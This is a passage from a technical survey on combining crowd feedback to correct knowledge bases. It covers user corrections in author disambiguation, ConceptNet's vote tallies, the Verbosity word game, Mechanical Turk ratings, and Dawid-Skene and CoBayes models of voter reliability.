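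Wick and colleagues treat each user correction as one more piece of evidence rather than as an order, because users are sometimes wrong and sometimes disagree, and a correction can go out of date. Suppose the database lists two people called F. Pereira, one who works on the programming language Prolog and one who works on natural language processing, and a user notes that they are the same man. The program creates two new records, one with each set of keywords, and labels both with the user's opinion that they belong together. It then keeps trying different groupings of all the records, merging some and splitting others. A grouping that puts the two new records together gets a small bonus, which the program weighs against its other evidence about co-authors, venues and topics.

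To test this, the researchers sorted author records with the name F. Pereira by hand, according to the real person each referred to. Their program's first attempt had a precision of 80%, meaning roughly that 80% of the links it made were right. Its F1 score, which combines precision with completeness, was only 54%, implying that it had found about 41% of the links it should have made. Its main fault was listing one person as several. The researchers then gave it simulated corrections, each stating that two of the listed authors were the same person. They counted a correction as good if the merger would raise the F1 score and as bad if it would lower it.

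With good corrections, the program that treated them as evidence did better than two versions that had to carry them out, even though every correction was an improvement and those two versions applied them all. Wick and colleagues attribute this largely to the effects on other records. After the program merged the Fernando Pereira of language processing with the Fernando Pereira of machine learning, it correctly moved 18 more records into the merged entry, because the fuller entry was easier to match. The other two versions left those 18 for users to fix one by one. The researchers report the advantage as an additional 43% improvement, but they don't say whether that is a percentage of the score or of the gain in it.

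The version that obeyed corrections quickly lost precision when they were bad. The evidence-based program did not get worse after twenty bad corrections in a row. Its F1 score even rose after some of them, because a merger can be wrong overall and still join a few records that belong together.

The test covers one ambiguous name and uses program-generated corrections, so it provides little evidence about the mistakes real users make. It also leaves the reliability of individual users to later work. Still, it shows that a correction can do what Kisiel wanted visitors' feedback to do. Because the user's note identifies which records belong together, it can change decisions about records the user never mentioned.

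### Corrections that lose their target

A correction is also harder to apply when nobody is sure whom it is about. In *Entity-centric Attribute Feedback for Interactive Knowledge Bases* (2017), Kobren, Monath and McCallum describe an author profile for "S. Jones" that mixes up two people. One wrote papers with P. Wadler, and the other wrote one with A. Tyas. A visitor who thinks the profile is the first person's will remove Tyas as a co-author, and one who thinks it is the second's will remove Wadler. Both corrections are right, though they seem to conflict. Together they are good evidence that the profile should be split in two, but a system that treated them as votes for and against the same profile would cancel them out.

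Even a clear correction may leave most of the possibilities open. The profile combines three papers, which could be the work of one, two or three people, so there are five ways to group them. When the visitor strikes out Tyas, that rules out only the grouping with all three papers together, and the program still has to work out where to divide them. The arithmetic is the same as with the screwdriver. With only two papers, the same click would settle the grouping, and would also separate the other paper from every record in the database that lists Tyas.

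When new papers arrive, the program regroups its records, and it may split a profile that a visitor has already corrected or merge it with another. If a visitor added an employer to the mixed profile of S. Jones, it is unclear which of the two people should keep it after a split. Kobren, Monath and McCallum (2019) call this problem identity uncertainty in *Integrating User Feedback under Identity Uncertainty in Knowledge Base Construction*. They turn each piece of feedback into a separate record, a "feedback mention", which the program groups along with the papers. When it regroups them, the feedback can move with the records it fits best.

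The dissertation *Reasoning About User Feedback Under Identity Uncertainty in Knowledge Base Construction* adds that feedback has "packaging", which identifies the person the feedback concerns, and a "payload", which carries the correction. A bare thumbs-down has no packaging, so once the claim it was attached to has changed, a program cannot tell from the mark what the voter was looking at.

Kobren and colleagues found in their experiments that feedback mentions beat the alternatives in 70% of conditions, though this figure does not show by how much. The dissertation describes a test of the approach on data from a conference-management system that real people use and correct, and reports that their feedback made the knowledge base more correct and more complete.

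### The price of a better answer

Richer feedback takes more work to give, and how much more depends on how you measure the work. In the 2017 experiments, Kobren and colleagues compared two simulated users who were never wrong. One answered yes or no when asked whether two records belonged to the same person or company. The other saw the combined details of the two records and could strike out a wrong detail or add a missing one. The researchers counted how many questions each user had to answer before every record was placed correctly.

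When each question had to concern a profile that the user was already looking at, correcting details took fewer questions than right-or-wrong marks in 21 of 24 conditions. In one condition, which used company names in patents, it took 9,340 questions instead of 31,655, about 70% fewer. But the benefit depended heavily on how the program chose its questions. With one method, the two kinds of feedback took nearly the same number of questions on patents, in one case 21,785 and 21,792.

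These totals treat a look through a list of co-authors and venues as equal to one yes or no. Angell, Monath and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Correlation Clustering with Existential Cluster Constraints*, used a fairer measure. Their users describe a person who ought to exist in the database: there is an Alice R. Smith, for instance, who never wrote with Bob Johnson. If the program has merged her with another Alice Smith, who often did, this one statement separates them. The researchers counted each detail in a statement as one selection, and each yes-or-no judgement about a pair of records as two, one for each record. They simulated users on three collections of author records until the program had every author right:

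| Collection | Records | Statements about people | Selections in them | Judgements about pairs | Selections in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 315 | 14 | 32 | 40–42 | 80–84 |
| QIAN | 410 | 27 | 65 | 73–76 | 146–152 |
| SCAD-zbMATH | 1,196 | 139 | 361 | 338–358 | 676–716 |

Statements about people needed 47% to 62% fewer selections, but much of that reduction comes from counting each pair as two selections. If a program picked the pair and the user only pressed yes or no, each judgement would take one click. The 338 to 358 judgements on the largest collection would then take slightly fewer clicks than the 361 selections. That comparison, however, favours the pairs, because the simulated user knew the right answer when choosing them, and a program without that answer would have to ask about more pairs.

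Neither measure includes the effort of working out what feedback to give. The 315 PubMed records had 14,093 different features, such as names, co-authors and fragments of titles. The simulated user could pick an informative one because it had the correct grouping to compare with. A human visitor would have to know, for example, that Alice R. Smith never wrote with Bob Johnson, but someone who only suspects that a profile mixes two people can still press "wrong".

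The extra effort can be small if the interface is good. On the profile page that Kobren and colleagues sketch, every co-author and venue has its own X, so rejecting one takes a single click, the same as a thumbs-down on the whole profile. NELL could have shown "screwdriver: animal" beside the claim about pests, with a button for each. Writing out a reason can also be quick. Crowd workers who rate how relevant web pages are to a search have given reasons in almost no extra time once they were used to the task. But they were paid to read the pages closely, unlike casual visitors to NELL's website.

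A detailed correction can also do more harm when it is false. Striking out a co-author by mistake may separate an author from dozens of his own papers, whereas a mistaken yes or no about two records at first affects only those two. Angell and colleagues leave false statements, malicious or not, to future work, and the 2017 comparison also assumed that users made no errors. The evidence-based program of Wick and colleagues did receive false corrections and could override them, but only when its other records provided enough evidence.

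## Open Mind Common Sense and Verbosity, where the crowd supplied the statements

NELL's visitors could mark only what the program had already collected from web text, but in Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, the public also wrote the statements. Push Singh, Marvin Minsky, Catherine Havasi and others began the project in 1999 and opened its website a year later, and it ran until 2016. In *Open Mind Common Sense*, Havasi recalls that she used to call the idea "harnessing the power of bored people on the internet".

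Open Mind Common Sense had good reason to ask people instead of reading the web. Havasi, Speer and Alonso (2007) point out in *ConceptNet 3* that someone who says "I bought groceries" is unlikely to add that he used money. People rarely write down what everybody knows, so a program that learns from text will have trouble finding it. By 2007 the project had 14,000 registered English-language contributors and more than 700,000 pieces of information. The English collection eventually passed a million sentences.

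### How a statement earned its score

Contributors typed free sentences or filled in templates such as "___ can be used to ___". A program matched each sentence against a list of patterns and stored it as a link between two concepts in a network called ConceptNet.

To recognize the same statement in different words, the program removed punctuation and minor words, cut the remaining words to their stems and sorted the stems alphabetically. "An endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci". The grouping was deliberately rough and treated "a dog house" and "a house dog" as the same concept, so two people can seem to agree when they have typed statements about different things.

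Each statement in ConceptNet 3 has a reliability score, which is a running tally, not a probability. A new statement starts at 1, for the person who entered it. Each person who later independently enters the same statement adds a point, and a visitor who rates it can add or subtract one. In 2007 most points came from repeated entries. The website also used its statements to draw analogies. When two things had many statements in common, the site took another statement about one and asked a visitor whether it was also true of the other. The site treated statements with a score of zero or below as unreliable and left them out of these analogies.

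If three people enter "sauce is a part of pizza", the statement's score is 3. Each visitor who votes against it lowers the score by 1, so three such votes bring it to 0.

Adding points this way amounts to Bayes' rule if all contributors are equally reliable and independent. At 80% reliability, each point multiplies the odds by 4. A statement that began at even odds would have a probability of 0.80 at a score of 1, 0.94 at 2 and 0.98 at 3. But the highest-scoring English statement, "Dogs are a kind of animal", came from 101 users, and by the same arithmetic its odds would be a 61-digit number to 1.

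ConceptNet did not take such totals at face value. A statement's weight in analogies grew with the logarithm of its score. Havasi and colleagues don't print the exact formula, and a bare logarithm would give a new statement no weight at all, so take the following as an illustration:

weight = log₂(1 + score)

A score of 1 gives a weight of 1, a score of 3 gives 2, and a score of 101 gives about 6.7. The hundred people who repeated the statement about dogs together add less than six times what the first person contributed. The logarithm limits how far a popular statement can outweigh the rest, but it doesn't change the order, so a falsehood that more people enter than a truth still has the greater weight.

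A single careless vote can lower a true statement's score from 1 to 0 and remove it from the analogies, while the statement about dogs could survive a hundred such votes. The score also doesn't show disagreement, since a statement with a score of 1 may have had no votes, or ten in favour and ten against.

Havasi and colleagues describe the statements that scored zero or below as mostly unhelpful or nonsensical, like "Joe is a cat" and "A garage is for asdfghjkl". A low score did not mean that the opposite was true. ConceptNet recorded that something was not so by storing a negative statement, such as "People don't want to be hurt", which could also have a high score.

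### What repetition measures

When two people type the same sentence, they show that it comes to mind easily. Its truth may be one reason, but the wording of the prompt is another. A sister project in Brazil had collected about 160,000 statements in Portuguese, far fewer than the English site, yet its statements tended to have higher scores. The top one, "People sleep when they are tired", came from 318 users. That is about three times the score of the statement that dogs are animals, but it doesn't make the statement about sleep three times as well established. All the Portuguese statements had been entered through templates rather than as free text, and Havasi and colleagues suggest that this made people's entries coincide more often.

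A repeated entry, like any vote, has a likelihood ratio, but the score adds one point whatever that ratio is. The ratio is high for a sentence that people would type only because they believe it, and close to 1 for a sentence they would type anyway, because of a running joke or a quirk of the form.

A lack of repetition is weak evidence too, because there are far more true statements than anyone will think to enter twice. Some researchers nonetheless used the score as a quality filter. *BagPack* (2009), a study of how to represent relations between words, started from a ConceptNet release with more than 200,000 assertions and dropped those with a score below 3. *A semantic network-based evolutionary algorithm for computational creativity* (2014) also set a minimum score. A cut-off of 3 removes nonsense that nobody has voted down, but it also removes every true statement that only one or two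 people entered, unless other visitors have voted for it.

### A game that rewarded the wrong thing

Open Mind Common Sense also took in statements from Verbosity, an online word game that Luis von Ahn's research group introduced in 2006. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), the game pairs two strangers for six minutes, and they take turns as narrator and guesser. The narrator sees a secret word and describes it by completing sentence templates, without using the word. For "laptop", the narrator might choose "it has" and type "a keyboard". Both players win points when the guesser types the secret word.

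The survey argues that narrators have an incentive to use common-sense facts, because these help the guesser find the word quickly. But a hint about sound or spelling can work just as well. *Collective acquisition of common sense knowledge*, a set of university lecture slides, gives two statements that came from such hints: "passion looks like fashion" and "wander is a type of wonder". A guesser who reads "fashion" may well think of "passion", in which case the players succeed at the game but the database gets a false statement about passion.

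A correct guess shows only that the clue led a second person to the word. If clues that merely sound like the word succeed as often as factual ones, a correct guess has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the truth of the statement, however many points it earns.

Repetition can make this worse, because a word has many properties and few near-rhymes. For example, if 100 narrators each give one clue for the same secret word, 80 might state facts, spread evenly over 40 different facts, while the other 20 are split evenly between two sound-alikes. Each fact then appears twice and each sound-alike ten times, so the two bad statements top the list even though only a fifth of the clues were bad.

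These narrators' clues are not independent evidence, because the narrators share a habit and were given the same word. Checking for copied entries would not reveal the problem, because the narrators never saw one another's clues.

The slides list the rules for cleaning up the clues:

- Accept statements that players asserted more than once, and statements that came first in the order of clues.
- Make an exception for "it has", which players frequently misused.
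- Remove clues that sound like the secret word.
- Remove clues that contain certain forbidden words, such as "letter" and "rhyme".

The order of the clues probably helps because a narrator tries a plain description first and turns to wordplay when the guesser is stuck. The forbidden words catch clues that confuse a word with the thing it names, such as "It has six letters", which is true of the word "laptop" but false of the machine. In Kisiel's example of Apple and the garbage trucks, the person and the database were likewise dealing with different claims.

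Such filters are easy to apply, and they catch bad statements that pass the repetition test, because a shared trick leaves a recognizable pattern. But they can also remove good statements. A ban on "letter" would remove "a mailbox has letters", and a sound filter strict enough to catch "passion" and "fashion" might reject the statement that a mouse can live in a house. Somebody also has to notice a trick before writing a rule against it. The filters would miss a popular misconception about laptops, which would easily pass the repetition test without sounding like "laptop" or containing a forbidden word.

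### What the volunteers' statements were worth

Despite these faults, most of what people typed into Open Mind Common Sense was sensible. In a 2002 evaluation that Havasi and colleagues cite, human judges rated three quarters of a random sample of statements "largely true" and thought 84% were common enough for someone to know by high school. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) cites a similar figure for ConceptNet, where human evaluators considered 15.5% of the assertions false or vague.

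Havasi and colleagues also compared ConceptNet with WordNet, a dictionary-like network that experts at Princeton built by hand. They took ConceptNet's statements of the form "X is a kind of Y" in which X and Y were single words. WordNet had entries for both words in 5,595 of these statements, and 2,530 of those, or 45%, matched WordNet. When the researchers shuffled the words to make nonsense such as "soy is a kind of peninsula", only 4% matched.

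A disagreement with WordNet didn't necessarily mean the volunteers were wrong. The researchers examined ten disagreements and judged that five came from gaps in WordNet, which, for instance, had no link from cats to predators. Of the other statements, two were unreliable ("Swordfish is a novel" and an offensive statement), two were vague, and the program had misparsed one. A similar sample from a comparison with another expert resource included "The president is a liar". Many people might enter that opinion independently, and each entry would raise its tally.

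Collecting statements this way cost very little compared with Cyc, an earlier common-sense project that paid trained engineers to write its entries in formal logic from 1984 onwards. Volunteers needed no training and wrote in ordinary language, and their work outlasted the website. ConceptNet's *en word play*, an entry in version 5.8, still lists them among its sources. An application that can tolerate one bad statement in six gets a lot from such a collection, including facts that web text leaves unstated.

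### Paying other people to judge

Having different people write and judge the statements removes one source of trouble, since a judge has no secret word to get across. Gordon, Van Durme and Schubert (2010), in *Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge with Mechanical Turk*, tried this with workers from Amazon's online labour market. The statements were general claims, such as "a philosopher may have a conviction", that a program called KNEXT had extracted from text, mostly from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts.

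Workers saw 20 statements at a time and rated each on a five-point scale from "I agree" (1) to "I disagree" (5). Each rating had to cover whether the statement was clear, plausible, general, and neither too specific nor too vague to be useful, which is a lot for one answer. The instructions gave "a cocktail party can be at Scotch Plains Country Club" as a bad statement because it is too specific, though it may well be true.

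The first round was open to any worker whose employers had approved at least 90% of their earlier jobs. The researchers measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation among workers in India, who completed 60 of the 100 sets, was only 0.065. Among workers in the United States and Australia it was 0.508, not far below the 0.6 to 0.8 that the researchers had previously reached among themselves. The workers in India took a median of 201.5 seconds, compared with 115.5 for the others, so they had not rushed. Gordon and colleagues suggest that command of English or attention to the task may explain the difference in agreement, and they limited later rounds to the United States.

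Five workers rated each set. The researchers then screened individual workers, rejecting work that was improbably fast or differed strongly from the rest. They also identified a more trustworthy group, whose three highest correlations with other workers averaged above 0.3.

| Round | Source of statements | Mean rating, all workers | Mean rating, trusted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | British National Corpus | 2.59 | 2.71 |
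| 3 | British National Corpus | 2.80 | 2.83 |
| 4 | British National Corpus | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| 5 | British National Corpus | 2.76 | 2.89 |
| 6 | Weblogs | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| 7 | Wikipedia | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Lower ratings are more favourable, so the trusted group was slightly harsher in most rounds. Gordon and colleagues suggest that casual workers may approve a statement because they think the researchers want them to, or may simply click the top option, which was "I agree". A correlation test is well suited to catching such people, because someone who gives every statement the same rating can't correlate with anybody, even if most of the statements deserve that rating.

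The screening made only a modest difference to accuracy. One of the researchers rated 100 statements from the third round, and the correlation between his ratings and the workers' rose from 0.507 to 0.532 when he counted only the trusted group. In ten sets, the researchers had also picked the best and worst statements in advance. Workers gave these the expected extreme rating 65% of the time, compared with 68% for the trusted group.

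A clearer question seems to have helped more. The average correlation in the third round was only 0.34, even though all the workers were American. One worker said she was unsure whether the statement she had to agree with was "a positive or negative", and a few people's ratings were so opposed to everyone else's that they may have been using the scale backwards. For the fourth round, the researchers asked whether each item was a good statement of general knowledge, reversed the order of the options and coloured them red to green. The correlation rose to 0.47, but because they made these changes together, it is impossible to say which of them mattered.

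Workers mostly chose the two ends of the finer scale and rarely "I'm not sure", so it added less than one might expect. In the fifth round, they could mark a statement as incoherent before rating its quality. They did so 14% of the time, and "bad" ratings became correspondingly rarer. Evidently, some of the earlier low ratings had meant that the worker couldn't understand the statement.

The experiment used $100 in Amazon credit and produced average ratings for almost 3,000 statements. At the later rate of seven cents per set, five opinions on one statement cost less than two cents. The ratings could also help correct the program that produced the statements. Gordon and colleagues recorded which KNEXT rule generated each statement, and the average rating per rule ranged from 1.6 to 4.8. They hoped to repair or drop the worst rules, which would improve statements that no worker had seen.

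Choosing trustworthy workers by their agreement with other workers has the same weakness as counting repeated entries. If most workers share a misconception, the test favours those who hold it and may reject a worker who knows better. The researchers' ratings guarded against this, but only for the small sample they had time to check. A worker who disagrees with everyone may still be useful, since a system that detects a reversed scale can flip the ratings back.

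## CoBayes and the problem of which voters to believe

The simplest way to combine right-or-wrong votes is to go with the majority. If people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right in a bigger crowd. Three people who are each right 62% of the time reach a correct majority 68% of the time, and eleven do so 80% of the time.

That condition has to hold for every claim, not just on average. Under the definition of competence in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), each person must be more likely right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is true. Someone who approves everything fails this test, because he is wrong about every false claim. A whole crowd can fail it on questions where most people share a misconception. Given the 62% average accuracy that Stinson and colleagues found, a majority of ten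 independent judgements should have been right about 77% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The real majorities were right only about 70% of the time.

*CoBayes* (Kasneci, Van Gael and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a crowd failing on the claim that Barack Obama has won a Grammy Award, which is true but which most people may not know. Suppose one visitor in ten knows this, and the others press "wrong" 70% of the time because the claim sounds unlikely. A visitor's vote is then correct only 37% of the time. A majority of eleven visitors is right 18% of the time, and a majority of 101 less than 1% of the time, so a bigger crowd makes the verdict worse.

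### Giving better voters more weight

A well-informed minority can prevail only if its votes count for more. Bayes' rule determines how much more. A thumbs-up from a voter with reliability r multiplies a claim's odds by r/(1 − r), and a thumbs-down divides them by it, so in logarithms the update is a sum:

new log odds = old log odds + Σ vᵢ log(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ))

Here vᵢ is +1 if voter i presses thumbs-up and −1 for thumbs-down. The weight of a vote is therefore log(r/(1 − r)). If the votes are independent given the truth, and the reliabilities are correct, no other way of combining the votes gives the right verdict more often.

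| Reliability | Weight (natural log) | Equivalent number of 60% voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

Suppose a claim starts with a score of 0.50. A voter who is right 90% of the time presses thumbs-up, and two voters who are right 60% of the time press thumbs-down. Although the majority rejects the claim, the weights are 2.20 in favour and 0.81 against, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is true, or a score of 0.80. It would take six of the weaker voters to outweigh the reliable one.

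Over many claims, a majority vote among these three people is right 79% of the time, while the reliable voter alone is right 90% of the time. The weighted rule always gives the reliable voter's answer here, so it is also right 90% of the time, but it uses the two weaker voters' votes to set the confidence. The answer's probability is 0.95 if both weaker voters agree with it, 0.90 if they split, and 0.80 if both disagree.

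Majority vote is the special case in which the claim starts at even odds and every voter has the same reliability, above one half. A voter whose reliability is below one half gets a negative weight. Weights have no upper limit. If a system records a voter's reliability as exactly 1, that voter's weight is infinite and can overrule any number of others.

### Scoring voters without an answer key

A designer can measure voters' reliability on claims with known answers, but somebody has to supply those answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without them. Their problem came from medicine, where the entries in a patient's record contain errors and nobody may know the true answers. Their method starts with provisional answers and scores each observer by how often he matches them. It then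 uses those scores to weight the observations and revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

This is expectation maximization, the statistical method that NELL's training cycle resembled. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed answers most probable. They estimated separate error rates for each true category. With right-or-wrong votes, this gives the two approval rates needed for a likelihood ratio.

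*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method. It picks the most probable answer for each item at every round, whereas the original keeps a probability for each answer. Suppose five people vote on ten claims, and the method estimates one reliability for each person. On the first nine claims, Ann and Bob always side with the majority, while Cara, Dan and Eve each dissent alone three times. On the tenth, Ann and Bob vote "false" and the other three vote "true".

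| Voter | Matches with the majority | Weight | Matches after the tenth answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| Bob | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| Cara | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
| Dan | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
| Eve | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |

The first provisional answer to the tenth claim is "true", by three votes to two. When the votes are weighted by each person's matches, "false" has 4.39 and "true" has 2.54, so the answer changes to "false", with a probability of 0.86. Nobody supplied any correct answers. Ann's and Bob's votes count for more because they usually agreed with everyone else on the other nine claims, which the method treats as evidence that they know more.

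After the change, Ann and Bob have matched all ten answers, and their weights become infinite. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023) that the standard method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own results. Their software avoids this by giving each rater the equivalent of roughly eight imaginary ratings to start with, 60% of them correct. In the example, this lowers Ann's reliability from 1 to 14.8/18, or 0.82, and the tenth answer remains "false", with a probability of 0.86.

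The method fails when most voters share an error. Suppose that Cara, Dan and Eve learned astronomy from the same bad textbook and make the same five mistakes on ten claims about planets, while Ann and Bob are right about all ten. The majority answer always matches the textbook, so the three misinformed voters score ten out of ten against it, and Ann and Bob score five. Even with the eight imaginary ratings, the method estimates reliability at 0.82 for each of the three and 0.54 for Ann and Bob, and it gives the textbook's five false answers a probability of 0.99. Scoring the voters makes the shared error look more certain, since assuming that all five were 80% reliable would have given those answers a probability of 0.80.

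More rounds do not help, because the votes alone aren't enough to tell which side is right. If true and false claims are equally common, then for any set of answers and reliabilities, reversing every answer and replacing each reliability r with 1 − r leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. The method chooses between the two versions only because it starts from the majority's answers or assumes, as Pullin and colleagues do, that raters are usually better than a coin toss.

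A few known answers can settle which voters to believe. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels from two language models that classified how programmers had used AI. With only two raters, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the study set the starting error rates from 400 labels assigned by people.

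The claims voters choose can also make them look more or less reliable than they are. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, note that Dawid and Skene's model leaves out how hard an item is, how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. A visitor who votes only on obvious claims will build an excellent record, and the system will then give their votes too much weight on difficult ones.

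### Joining the votes to logical rules

Some claims in the knowledge base in the 2010 paper by Kasneci and colleagues followed logically from others, which provided evidence in addition to agreement among voters. If Ulm is in Germany and Germany is in Europe, then Ulm is in Europe. A vote on whether Ulm is in Germany should therefore affect the claim that Ulm is in Europe, even if nobody has voted on that claim.

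The model contains these quantities:

- each claim has an unknown truth value, true or false;
- each vote is a known mark of "true" or "false" by one user on one claim;
- each user has an unknown reliability, which is either one number or two, one for true claims and one for false.

The researchers built four versions. They used one or two reliabilities per user, and they either treated the claims as independent or linked them by rules. A rule works like this. Let a be "Ulm is in Germany", b be "Germany is in Europe" and c be "Ulm is in Europe". The model treats c as true if a and b are both true, or if c is true for some reason missing from the knowledge base. Call that missing reason d. If a, b and d are independent, then

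P(c) = 1 − (1 − P(a)P(b))(1 − P(d))

Suppose a has a probability of 0.60, b of 0.95 and d of 0.50, which gives c a probability of 0.79. If a user who is 80% reliable approves a, its probability rises to 0.86 and that of c rises to 0.91. If the same user rejects a, its probability falls to 0.27, but that of c falls only to 0.63, because d allows for the conclusion being true even when one argument for it fails.

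Votes on c also affect a and b, in the same way that a "wrong" on NELL's screwdriver claim spread doubt over its premises. The links soon form loops, since one user votes on many claims and one claim can support several others, and an exact calculation would take far too long. The researchers used an approximation called expectation propagation, which in outline works as follows:

1. Give every claim a starting probability and every user a starting reliability, with a measure of how uncertain that reliability is.
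2. Update each user's reliability by comparing his votes with the current probabilities of the claims.
3. Update each claim from its votes, giving more weight to users with higher reliability.
4. Pass the changes along the rules, from premises to conclusions and back.
5. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The measure of uncertainty keeps the program from treating a user as infallible after a few good votes. A user with 9 right votes out of 10 and a user with 90 out of 100 may have the same estimated reliability, but the next vote will change the estimate less for the user with the longer record.

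The researchers tested the model on 833 claims about prominent scientists and other figures from YAGO, an existing knowledge base. Because most of YAGO's claims are correct, they added 271 false ones by combining its names and relations at random. They checked the resulting 1,104 claims themselves and found 803 true and 301 false, so only 30 of the false claims were YAGO's own errors. The set included 329 pairs of claims that each implied another claim in the set. On Amazon's labour market, 111 workers cast 11,031 votes, about ten per claim, and were paid ten cents for a batch of up to five. They could look things up on the web.

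As a baseline, the researchers turned the votes on each claim into a probability with this formula:

P(claim is true) = (1 + number of "true" votes) / (2 + number of votes)

They measured error in bits. If a method gives the correct answer a probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 0.5, about a third of a bit for 0.8, and zero for 1.

All four versions did better than the baseline. The versions with one reliability per user had the lowest penalties when there were few votes, because they had fewer values to estimate. With more votes, the versions with two reliabilities per user did better, since they could account for people who approved or rejected nearly everything. The rules lowered the total penalty by about 50 bits, or about 0.05 bits per claim, before anyone had voted, but made hardly any difference once there were plenty of votes.

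The baseline is easy to beat on this measure because it can't become very confident. When ten people unanimously approve a claim, it gives only 11/12, or 0.92. The effect is clearest in a second test, which used 15 yes-or-no questions from a sixth-grade biology exam that 86 people had taken. The baseline's total penalty was 8.5 bits, while the version with rules and one reliability per user had a total of 0.00003 bits. Despite this large difference in confidence, the two may have got the same number of answers right. The baseline would get a penalty of 8.5 bits if about two-thirds of the people were right on each question, and the majority would then have been right on all 15 too.

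The model can turn a two-thirds majority into near-certainty because it treats the 86 people as independent. If 57 people answer yes and 29 answer no, and each is right two-thirds of the time, the odds in favour of yes are 2²⁸, or about 270 million to 1. The model happened to be right on all 15 questions. If it had been wrong on one, with its average confidence, the penalty for that answer alone would have been about 19 bits, more than twice the baseline's total.

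Kasneci and colleagues acknowledge that if enough reliable users are wrong about a claim, the model can settle on the wrong belief, and that it detects bad voters only because most of the others are right. They found nobody who consistently voted against the truth. Their 271 random falsehoods may also have made the crowd look better than it would on a real knowledge base. Few people believe that Barack Obama was born in Tirana, one of the false claims in the collection, but a program that reads the web will also pick up errors that many people believe.

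### Knowing whom to believe on which subject

The 2010 model gives a user the same reliability on every subject. If a physicist votes well on physics and badly on philosophy, the model averages the two records, giving her too little weight on physics and too much on philosophy. CoBayes replaces this single reliability with one that depends on both the user and the claim.

For each vote, CoBayes has an unknown yes-or-no variable for whether the user knows the answer. A user who knows it votes correctly. A user who doesn't know guesses, and is right with a probability q that CoBayes learns from the votes. If k is the probability that the user knows the answer, the vote is correct with probability

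r = k + q(1 − k)

To estimate k, CoBayes gives each user and each claim a short list of numbers, called traits. It multiplies the user's first trait by the claim's first trait, does the same with the second, and adds the results. It then adds adjustments for how knowledgeable the user is in general and how easy the claim is. Finally, it converts the total x to a probability between 0 and 1:

k = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

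Suppose a user's traits are (2, −1), the adjustments are zero, and q is 0.5. On a claim with traits (1, 0), the total is 2, so k is 0.88 and her vote is correct with probability 0.94. On a claim with traits (0, 1), the total is −1, so k is 0.27 and her vote is correct with probability 0.63. By the log-odds formula, her vote should count five times as much on the first claim as on the second.

CoBayes adjusts the traits to fit the pattern of who agrees with whom and on which claims, without any preset meaning for each trait. When the researchers plotted the traits, they could pick out a group of users who were good at historical questions, such as when or where somebody was born. The program alternates between updating these estimates of expertise and updating the claims, the probable correctness of the votes and the links between claims, until the results settle.

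The researchers used the same 1,104 claims and 11,031 votes as before. They described each claim by its relation (such as "born in"), its topic (physics, philosophy, politics or general knowledge) and an ID number. For each user they had only an ID number. They tried to collect age, gender and location in a second round, but many workers said they were from Antarctica, and the extra details didn't help.

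The researchers compared eleven configurations, which differed in what the program knew about claims and users and in whether it used traits. The simplest, which ignored all the descriptions and behaved much like a majority vote, had the highest penalties. A configuration that learned one reliability per user was close to the 2010 model. All six configurations with traits did better than the five without them. The researchers plotted the penalties as curves, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

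One comparison supports the idea that users have separate areas of expertise. Of two configurations that used every description of claims and users, the one with two traits did better than the one with none. But one of the two best configurations, as the paper describes it, used only each claim's topic and relation, and nothing about the user. If that is accurate, its success can't have come from identifying who was an expert in what. It may only have learned that people in general do better on some kinds of claim than on others, which is the item difficulty that Dawid and Skene's model leaves out.

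CoBayes also lacks the 2010 model's direct way to represent a user who approves everything, because its formula makes a user's chance of being right the same whether the claim is true or false. The 2010 model identified one such worker, whom CoBayes would represent as knowing a lot about some claims and little about others.

Adding the logical rules helped when votes were scarce, but from about four votes per claim, the versions with rules had higher penalties than those without. The researchers think the rigid rules made the program overconfident. Its ranking of the claims still improved as votes came in, and was almost perfect at about four votes per claim. A designer who checked only whether true claims ranked above false ones would therefore not have noticed that the rules were making the probabilities worse.

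A second test measured how well CoBayes could predict votes withheld from it. The same two configurations did best. This test needs no answer key, so any website could run it on its own visitors. But it measures how well a program predicts what people believe, and a program can correctly predict that most people will reject the claim about Obama's Grammy while being wrong about the award.

### What a yes or no leaves out

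Both Microsoft models learn about voters from their past votes, but voters could also state how sure they are of each answer. Suppose a voter is 95% sure of half her answers, 55% sure of the rest, and calibrated in both cases. She is right 75% of the time, so a system that has only her votes should assign each answer a 0.75 probability of being correct, for an average Brier penalty of 0.19. If she states her confidence, the penalty falls to 0.15.

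The loss also matters when people disagree. If one person rates a claim at 0.98 and four people rate it at 0.35, a majority vote rejects it by four to one. The plain average of the five ratings is 0.48, which narrowly rejects it too. Averaging the log odds gives 0.57 and accepts it, because near-certainty counts for much more than mild doubt. This is an improvement if people who say 0.98 are usually right.

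Stinson and colleagues had the data to test this: 451,200 ratings, since each of the 376 participants rated all 1,200 claims, over six sessions and with a limit of 20 seconds per claim. The researchers compared several ways of combining the ratings:

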